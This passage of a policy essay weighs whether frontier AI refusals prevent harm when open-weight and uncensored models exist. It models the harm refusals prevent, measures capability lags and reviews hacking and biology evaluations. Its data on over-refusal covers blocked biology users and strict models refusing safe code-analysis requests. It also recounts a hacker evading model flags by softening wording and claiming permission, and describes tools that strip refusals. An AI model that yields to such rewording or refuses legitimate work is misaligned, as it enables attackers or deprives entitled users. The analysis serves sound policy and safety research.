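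In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls the gap between frontier and open-weight models "preparation time" and puts it at four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that in 2026 his company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. He expected a strong open-weight model by the end of August and urged companies to start automating their security at once. More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter with the same message that month, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

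Defenders seem able to use the time. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, writes that defenders have fixed bugs found with frontier models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. Brockman had ChatGPT inspect his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. His story shows how quick defence can be, but it gives no reason to withhold a model from the public, because anyone could buy the model he used.

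The weak premise is that the people who need to prepare will do so. Finding a flaw does not help a hospital that takes a year to install the fix. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted a rise in attacks on vulnerabilities that were already known but unpatched. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that the public "hates preparing for impending threats, but loves reacting" to them afterwards. He expects governments to act on criminal misuse only after the first serious harm, though he does count on a lead of about six months to prepare for a takeover attempt by AI itself.

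A delay of a few months also matters much less in biology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He uses this to argue for mandatory testing before release. His point also implies that delaying a pandemic plot by six months achieves little unless something else stops the plot in that time.

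### Inconvenience and detection

Supporters of the friction view argue that many would-be wrongdoers act on impulse or put in little effort. Switching services after a refusal means finding another one, deciding whether to trust it and perhaps paying for it, so some people will drop the idea. Others will keep trying to trick the frontier model, which takes time and leaves a record that the lab can use against them.

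Ben Pouladian, an investor who writes about the AI industry, was using Claude to write an introduction to biotechnology when its biology safeguards repeatedly blocked him. This frightened him enough that he published a screenshot and an essay about it. He knew about the alternatives and could afford them, but he stayed with Claude because the trouble was "annoying enough to write about and not annoying enough to leave over". One lawful user is poor evidence about criminals, but if someone so well placed to switch did not bother, it would be surprising if everyone else did.

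Researchers have long observed that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. That favours the friction view as long as an uncensored model takes more trouble to use than ChatGPT. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by a researcher at Tech Against Terrorism, accepts the observation but argues that it counts against the friction view, because a model stripped of its refusals is also cheap, simple and easy to get. The article warns of a stripped frontier-level model "running as a hosted service from a permissive jurisdiction". By the end of August, Abliteration was selling something close to that from Palo Alto. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used as an assistant, involving at least 11 tools, but the count does not show how many of the plotters met a refusal first.

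Saxe believes that the risk of detection, as distinct from inconvenience, used to limit attackers' use of AI. Until the open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, a hacker who wanted a strong AI agent had to keep opening fake accounts at a frontier lab, talk the model into helping, and accept that the lab was logging everything. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon." A gang can now run GLM-5.2 on eight rented or purchased chips that nobody else monitors, and he expects a black market in hosted models to follow. He therefore supports the friction view for the period before GLM-5.2 and the displacement view since then.

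Anthropic still relies heavily on detection. When it launched Fable 5, it conceded that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak and said it aimed to make them "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. Partly for this purpose, it began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days.

The hacker in the Addis Ababa case was exposed by his own carelessness, which is a reason not to assume that frontier labs catch people who misuse their models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker toned down the wording, repeated that he had permission to test the system, and got his answer.

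### Driving honest users away

The backfire view is that refusals do more harm than they prevent. On this view, most people who ask about hacking or viruses have good reasons, and neither a model nor a classifier can reliably tell them from people with bad ones, because a defender studying an attack sends much the same text as an attacker. So refusals fall largely on honest people, who lose useful help or take their work elsewhere. If they go to a company that keeps no records, the lab can no longer see what they are doing. Their money may also help keep an uncensored host running for everyone, including criminals, because a host without paying customers such as security testers and novelists would be a small and risky business.

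Ng's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models would not help the defenders and an open one did. He would keep refusals for clear cases, such as detailed instructions for hurting people, and otherwise hold users responsible for what they do. Saxe finds it absurd to deny defenders Mythos, which is constantly monitored, when attackers already have GLM-5.2. Weidmann, who created the Heretic tool, told the US radio network NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

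Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks honest people. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says it deliberately set its classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless. After the launch, Abliteration appeared to be courting customers annoyed by the blocking. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen warned in Gizmodo of a coming "grey market" of companies selling stripped versions of the same models.

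There is less evidence that many customers leave because of refusals. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators warned that customers would be "incentivized to migrate to models from foreign vendors", but they were writing about unpredictable government restrictions on American models, not refusals. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, replied that Chinese models appeal to customers for broader reasons. A company that switches to save money would have done so regardless of refusals.

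Amodei also disputes the claim that open access favours defenders, and thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". Despite his complaints, Pouladian concedes that if a filter cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker, neither can the open model that the defender turns to, which will answer both.

A fifth view is that a lab should refuse to help with serious harm whatever other companies do.

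### Counting the harm that a refusal prevents

A short formula helps to locate the disagreement. For one type of request, such as requests for working malware:

harm prevented = N × r × h × (1 − s × q)

Users make N harmful attempts, and the frontier model's refusal holds on a share r of them. If the model complied, the expected harm per attempt would average h. Without substitutes, refusals would prevent N × r × h of harm. But a share s of refused users (the switching rate) take the request to another model, which enables a fraction q of the harm the frontier model would have enabled (the relative harm). A fraction s × q of the harm therefore still happens, and refusals prevent the rest, which is N × r × h × (1 − s × q).

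Suppose a lab receives 1,000 harmful requests and successfully refuses 800. If each answered request causes one unit of harm, answering those 800 would have caused 800 units.

- If half of the refused users switch and the substitute enables 60% as much harm, then s × q = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The refusals prevent 70% of the harm, or 560 units.
- If nine in ten switch and the substitute enables 95% as much harm, then s × q = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The refusals prevent 14.5%, or 116 units.

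The four views that depend on consequences amount to different guesses about s and q. The values below are made up to show the pattern.

| View | What it depends on | s | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Most people switch, and the substitute is nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% |
| Buying time | The substitute is much worse for now | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Friction | Few people switch | 0.2 | 0.95 | 81% |
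| Backfire | Most people switch, and the substitute is worse for the public | 0.9 | 1.2 | −8% |

Supporters of displacement have a harder case to make than their opponents, because they need both numbers to be high. The wide availability of uncensored models does not by itself prove displacement, since people might not use them or might get worse help from them. But a large capability gap matters little for tasks that an old model already does well, such as writing a convincing scam email.

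The variable q accounts for the effect of time. A substitute might enable 30% as much harm today and 95% in six months, once open-weight models have caught up. If defenders use those months to patch the systems the attacker wanted to break into, even an equally capable model will do less damage then than the frontier model would have done today.

A 14.5% reduction would be worth a great deal if the harm at stake is an epidemic, but it may not justify much inconvenience if the harm is a stolen password. This is why the formula includes h, and why adding up refusals across all topics would be misleading.

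Jailbreaks lower r, which multiplies everything else. For the hacker in Addis Ababa, r was close to zero because he got past every flag by rewording his requests. A lab whose refusals fail that easily prevents almost nothing, even if no substitute exists.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic's service passes it to a weaker Claude model, which may answer. Every blocked user switches to a substitute automatically, so s = 1, and the value of the block depends entirely on how much less the weaker model helps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the weaker model, Opus 5, cannot give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can.

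Within each type of request, the switching rate s should weight people by the harm they would do. Suppose 900 of 1,000 refused users are idly curious, would have done nothing with an answer, and give up. The other 100 plan to do harm, and all of them move to a model that is 95% as useful. Counting every user equally gives s = 0.1, so with q = 0.95 the formula gives 90.5% of the harm prevented. The true figure is 5%, because only the 100 who switched would have done any harm.

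Ordinary usage data does not show how much frontier refusals are worth. *RAW* (2026) estimates how refusals affect whether people keep using a model. It notes that refusals are concentrated on risky prompts, and that people who send these prompts are less likely to continue whatever reply they get. Someone who stops after a refusal might therefore have stopped anyway, and one service's logs do not show whether they gave up or went to another service.

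### The cost to legitimate users

The formula covers harmful attempts only. The losses of honest people need a term of their own:

net benefit = harm prevented − (legitimate requests × share refused × average cost of a refusal)

Reporting refusals of dangerous requests separately from refusals of legitimate ones makes it harder to use one to obscure the other. A lab can truthfully say that it blocks nearly every dangerous request without mentioning that it also blocks most cancer researchers. A critic's list of a hundred absurd refusals doesn't show that the policy is bad.

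The share of requests refused depends partly on how much work a lab puts into its safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In August it retrained the biology classifier and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, while checking that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests. If those results are accurate, the company reduced the burden on honest users without giving up much protection. Professional virology and drug development remained blocked, so some of the people with the most to gain still couldn't use Fable 5 for that work.

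How much a user loses from a refusal depends on what they do next. Pouladian lost some time but finished his project. Researchers lose very little if they find an equally good substitute, but if they give up, they lose whatever the model would have contributed.

This last possibility makes it hard to hold both the displacement and backfire views. If good substitutes are so easy to find that refusals barely slow criminals down, refusals should not hurt honest users much either. Both views can be right only if criminals switch more readily, or if defenders need a better model than attackers do. Saxe could argue that defenders do need a better model, because GLM-5.2 may be enough for an attacker who needs one way in, while a defender has to find and close all of them. Company rules might also keep a bank's security team from using an uncensored host that a criminal can join in minutes.

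### When the substitute is worse for the public

The value of q can exceed 1 even though an open-weight model is usually weaker than a frontier one. q compares the resulting harm, and the quality of the answer is only one cause of harm.

Even when a frontier model answers a dangerous question, the lab may notice the pattern of requests, close the account or alert the police. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a person with a private copy of an uncensored model faces none of this. Suppose the uncensored model gives 60% as much help as the frontier model, but the frontier lab's monitoring would stop half of the people misusing its model before they did any damage. The frontier model then leads to only half of the harm that its answers alone would cause, so q = 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which means the weaker model is more dangerous.

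Uncensored models can also differ from frontier models in their tone and training. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, worries less about the information they give than about their enthusiasm. He told NPR that some respond with bubbly lines like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb", which could push an isolated person further. Someone who has a model's weights can also train it for a harmful speciality. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, gives the example of further training on virology protocols.

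For refusals to increase harm overall, though, s × q has to exceed 1. If half of the refused users switch, the substitute has to be more than twice as harmful, while if 90% switch, it has to be more than about 1.11 times as harmful. The backfire view is therefore most plausible for determined people, who are likely to switch and whom a lab would have had some chance of catching. It also depends on the lab watching closely, since the kind of monitoring that failed to stop the Addis Ababa hacker would hardly raise q.

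### What refusal training can take credit for

Trained refusals are only one of the protections on a frontier lab's service. To estimate the value of refusal training alone, one has to imagine the same service without it and with everything else unchanged.

Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, trained refusals alone would stop 70, a classifier alone would stop 80, and the two together stop 90. Removing the refusal training would let ten more through, so it should be credited with adding only 10 of the 90 blocked requests. By the same test, the classifier adds 20. Either one would stop the remaining 60, so those would get through only if the lab removed both.

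Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two products with the same capabilities, of which only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although the tests did not include attempts to evade them. Since both products use the same underlying model, this protection should be credited to the classifiers rather than to refusal training.

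Bans and monitoring need separate treatment because they act on people over time. If a lab catches a user after the model has answered, it reduces the harm that follows from the answer, which lowers h. Refusal training can help the lab catch users, because someone who has to reword a request ten times leaves ten suspicious attempts in the log. It can also make this harder if a user leaves after the first refusal, since the lab may then have too little evidence to act on.

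The right value of r therefore depends on the decision. A lab should use 10% when deciding whether to relax its refusal training while keeping its classifiers, and 90% when deciding whether to publish its weights, because it could no longer enforce any of these protections on other people's copies.

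## How far the substitutes trail the frontier in capability

A person who takes a refused request to an open-weight model usually gets help from a weaker model. Researchers express the difference as a *capability lag*. A lag of five months means that today's best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed model did five months ago. The lag describes past releases and is a poor forecast, since the next strong open-weight model could arrive next week or next year.

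### How researchers measure it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the index to compare the best open and closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of it for cybersecurity.

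Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open one. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests. It sets thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold.

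The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran their own tests. AISI tested models on short hacking problems and on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the closed models most similar to GLM-5.2 were GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

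| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Overall | 4, on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Overall | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 3 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

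Open models have narrowed the gap in hacking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The overall lag may have grown slightly from the roughly three months Epoch estimated in October 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure it on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the same comparison gave a lag of 93 days, because no stronger open-weight model had been released in the 29 days since.

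Lee and Barry also seem to have measured the lag up to October. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes their result as a comparison between the best open model at the time and the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The open model was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public since August. Measured only up to that release, the lag would be four or five months, which fits AISI's range. The longer figure applies to a person whom Claude refuses today, because it includes the time since the open model's release.

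The choice of tests matters more. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
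| ExploitBench (building software exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the ceiling on the science questions, so that test barely distinguishes them. The gap is wide on the harder tests. PortBench is also private, so Z.ai could not have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's private test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

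*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across many developers, with a lag almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. This is probably because developers train on problems that resemble the public tests, sometimes by accident. The paper suggests, as speculation, that the gap on real work is larger still. However, private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Those lower scores may still be a fair measure of the substitutes, since a customer of a hosted uncensored model could get the same faulty setup.

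Even two indexes from the same company can rank models differently. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis's main index put the model ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's Progress Index, which Raschka chose because its scale stays the same over time, Kimi and Fable 5.1 were level. Sources disagree more about Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, while SemiAnalysis says in *Are open models catching up* that it finally closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old by then.

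The two ends of AISI's "four to seven months" estimate come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On long simulated attacks, with a limit of 100 million tokens, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. That suggests open models are weaker at sustaining a long attack than at solving separate problems. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it had few of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lost track of its plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined user might do slightly better.

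Scores for individual models are uncertain too. Epoch gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval extends from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. Epoch's average lag of four months is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that a lab may have reached a given score privately, well before the public release. That would make the true gap between the labs and everyone else larger, but it has little bearing on the value of a refusal, which depends on how the substitutes compare with the models that refuse requests. Nobody outside the lab can send a request to an unreleased model, so nobody switches from one to a substitute.

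### What a few months meant for Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability a week later. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a copy of V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model scores points for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the software to making it run any code the attacker chooses.

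K3 scored 32% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an average of 76% for the leading US models. The gap was wider at the last stage, full code execution, which an attacker usually needs. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the US models. K3 would therefore have been almost useless for producing a finished browser exploit, though decent for help with the early stages.

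The testers had turned off the US models' external safeguards, which makes this the right comparison for relative harm.

K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

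An attacker can make up for some unreliability by trying again. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might shut the attacker out after a few failed attempts.

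K3 was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who collected Claude's answers to train another model would have got few good examples of exploits. If this is right, frontier safeguards also make the substitutes worse at building exploits, a benefit that the switching rate doesn't measure.

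### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Whatever caused K3's weakness did not hold other open models back for long. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and Epoch AI later tested it on Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive them in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a website for the attacker to be able to copy files from the victim's computer.

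The task resembles ExploitBench, where the model also starts from a patch. The browsers and set-ups differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but K3 had completed no exploits on ExploitBench a few months earlier. A frontier lab's refusal to give this particular kind of help probably became much less valuable in August.

Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, improved just as abruptly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task. On a hacking test where K3 had scored 33%, an early version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, before Moonshot deliberately lowered its score. A developer that trains for a particular skill can eliminate its lag in that skill in three months, even though the average lag changes slowly.

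AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the released version of Kimi with June's Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without classifiers. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones, and neither completed the hardest. Kimi's weights were published five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. Both open and frontier models have improved, so an attacker can do far more with an open model today than in the spring.

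### What uncensored services actually run

Many sellers of uncensored access run models much weaker than the best open-weight model. The strongest uncensored models on sale in October were versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Lee and Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as closed models from March or April 2026. By early December, a customer using the uncensored version was about eight months behind the frontier in hacking, assuming that removing refusals did not make the model less capable.

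Removing the refusals adds only weeks to the delay. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that K3, the model K3.1 Pro is built on, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, while eight H200 chips hold about 1,130. A seller offering K3.1 Pro without refusals therefore needs a larger and more expensive set of machines than GLM-5.3 runs on, and enough customers to pay for it.

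Models with 24 billion parameters or fewer are at the other end of the market. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the best models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within about a year. If Venice's commissioned model was a year behind when it went on sale in July 2025, it is almost two and a half years behind now, and the old Dolphin models that many hobbyists' applications run on are probably further behind. Models like these can write a love scene or a plausible scam email but would be of little use for attacking a company's network.

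The relative harm of an uncensored model depends heavily on which one a refused user finds. Someone who searches for "uncensored AI" may well end up with a small, old model and conclude that the task can't be done.

Removing refusals can also damage a model. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper popularized weight editing, found that the edit barely changed chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics but consistently lowered their scores on a test of truthfulness. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that the effect on performance varies with the tool and the model. On school-level mathematics problems, it ranged from a slight gain to a loss of almost 19 percentage points.

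These studies used much smaller models than GLM-5.3 and did not test hacking, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals in place. Still, a competent edit to remove refusals probably lowers a model's capability only slightly. On Epoch's index, eight points corresponded to a lag of about four months, so a model that lost two points would fall about one month further behind. A clumsy edit could do far more damage, and a customer would have trouble noticing because the model's answers would sound just as confident.

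### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can make a stripped model less dangerous by leaving certain material out of its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data before it released the weights. The model's score on the hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

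Leaving out the cyberattack material lowered the score disappointingly little. The full training had raised it from K3's 33% to 90.5%, and leaving out that material reduced the 57.5-point gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from training in ordinary programming and in carrying out long tasks, which attackers also need. The version that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests was the one trained without the cyberattack material.

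Moonshot also started from a finished model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text. Filtering that original text is more thorough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models stayed ignorant of this material even after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of it, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

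Filtering training data should work better for biology than for hacking. The knowledge that makes a virologist dangerous is in a fairly small, recognisable body of text, whereas being excellent at finding bugs to fix them takes most of the same skills as exploiting them. If a lab filtered out everything useful to a hacker, few programmers would want to buy its model.

### What defenders have to do in the time

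The view that refusals buy time depends on how long defenders need compared with how long the lag lasts. Suppose that a frontier model gains a dangerous ability and open-weight models match it *L* months later. Defenders need *D* months to make the ability much less useful to attackers. If attackers had the ability from the start, they would have *D* months of opportunity. If frontier refusals hold and defenders start immediately, attackers have only *D* − *L* months, or none at all if *L* is longer. So:

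share of the exposure avoided = min(*L*, *D*) ÷ *D*

With a lag of five months, a software company that needs three months to find and fix its flaws avoids all of the exposure. A hospital that needs a year avoids five-twelfths, or 42%. A defence that takes five years to build avoids 8%. If defenders start only when the open-weight model appears, they avoid none of the exposure, however long the lag.

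Defenders also need access to the ability before attackers get it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders and announced an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. About two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Anthropic had kept the ability from attackers by restricting access, but OpenAI had to rely on refusals and classifiers until GLM-5.3 came out in August. Defenders had roughly four months between the releases of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

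Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes in favour of open models, thinks the danger was overstated. He argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview and that little had changed since its release. That was before "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. He still expects an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse. The absence of a catastrophe fits his view, but it would also fit if defenders had used their four months well, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

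The Firefox test shows that finding flaws early is not enough. GLM-5.3 built its exploits from fixes that Mozilla had already written. Publishing those fixes showed attackers where the flaws were, and users were exposed for the days or weeks until they received the update. Now that an open model can do this, software makers have to get every patch to users before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and no future lag between open and frontier models will help. The best use of the months before August would have been learning to ship updates faster.

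Not everyone can do that. Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, counters that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. Both could be right about different defenders. Automatic updates can protect most of a browser's users in days, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, in which case a five-month lag only delays the danger.

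### Biology

Less is known about open models' abilities in biology than in hacking. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier in both fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models do, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Detailed wrong answers would waste a bad actor's time. GLM-5.2 is close to the best models in general science, scoring 74.5% on olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 83% for Mythos Preview.

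High scores don't necessarily mean a model can help a beginner make something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

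The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and computational problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models evidently helped people reach right answers well before they helped them much with lab work, where a beginner can fail for reasons that never come up in a written question, such as contaminating a dish of cells.

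The laboratory result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but open models have since overtaken them. The best closed models in July 2025 scored a little over 147 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed that score in January 2026, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are stronger still. A novice refused by a frontier model can therefore already use a better model than the trial's participants had. It is not known whether that model would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. This is the most important result to obtain, because it would show whether frontier refusals in biology withhold a real ability or one that the substitutes also lack.

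If today's frontier models give novices substantial help with laboratory work and open models don't yet, refusals are very valuable while that gap lasts. A lag of four to eight months is enough to stop someone who would otherwise act this year. It hinders a patient group much less, because laboratory work takes months anyway and the group can start with a weaker model and switch when a better one appears. And if biological defences take years to build, as Amodei argues, a delay of a few months removes only a small part of the period of exposure. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the few defences that governments and companies could expand within a few months.

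## What frontier models refuse and hosted open models answer

A refused user needs a substitute that is willing as well as able to help. Ordinary open-weight models accept nearly all technical hacking requests, even with their refusals left in place. Many of them still refuse openly violent or criminal requests, so an uncensored version makes a large difference for those. The strictest frontier models refuse far more of the hacking requests, but they also turn away many people who have good reasons for asking.

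### How ten models handled hacking requests

The most detailed comparison covers hacking. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, collected 430 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities, mostly from public databases, and made three requests about each:

- Security analysis: read the source code, find a flaw and explain it.
- Proof of concept: starting from a description of the flaw, write a minimal demonstration that it is real.
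- Exploit: starting from the same description, build a working attack.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a 2016 flaw in PHP. The analysis explains how PHP mishandles certain errors, the proof of concept crashes PHP, and the exploit lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server.

The researchers counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, since some only crash a program and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how much work an attacker would still have to do. A score of 1 means the proof of concept shows that the flaw exists, but turning it into an attack would take major new research. A score of 4 means it already does damage or needs only a trivial change, such as a different file name. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky, which gave them 587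 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

The scores are partly subjective. Two experts gave a proof of concept the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. To check the scale, the researchers gave two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asked for the exploit. With a proof of concept that scored 4, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. With a proof of concept that scored 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14 without one, and Xiaomi's MiMo succeeded on 18, compared with 11. So the scores do reflect real help with writing exploits.

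Seven closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI and three open-weight models each attempted all 1,290 requests once. Five of the closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol) refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

| Model | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused | Verified success on risky requests |
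|---|---|---|---|
| The five strictest closed models | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

The five strictest models refused even to write proofs of concept that do little more than crash a program. Requests for these make up 27% of the safe requests, so GPT-6 Astra, which refused 28%, turned down only five requests to read code and explain what was wrong with it. Opus 5.5 refused 62%, including nearly half of these analysis requests.

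Saebo and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one number:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

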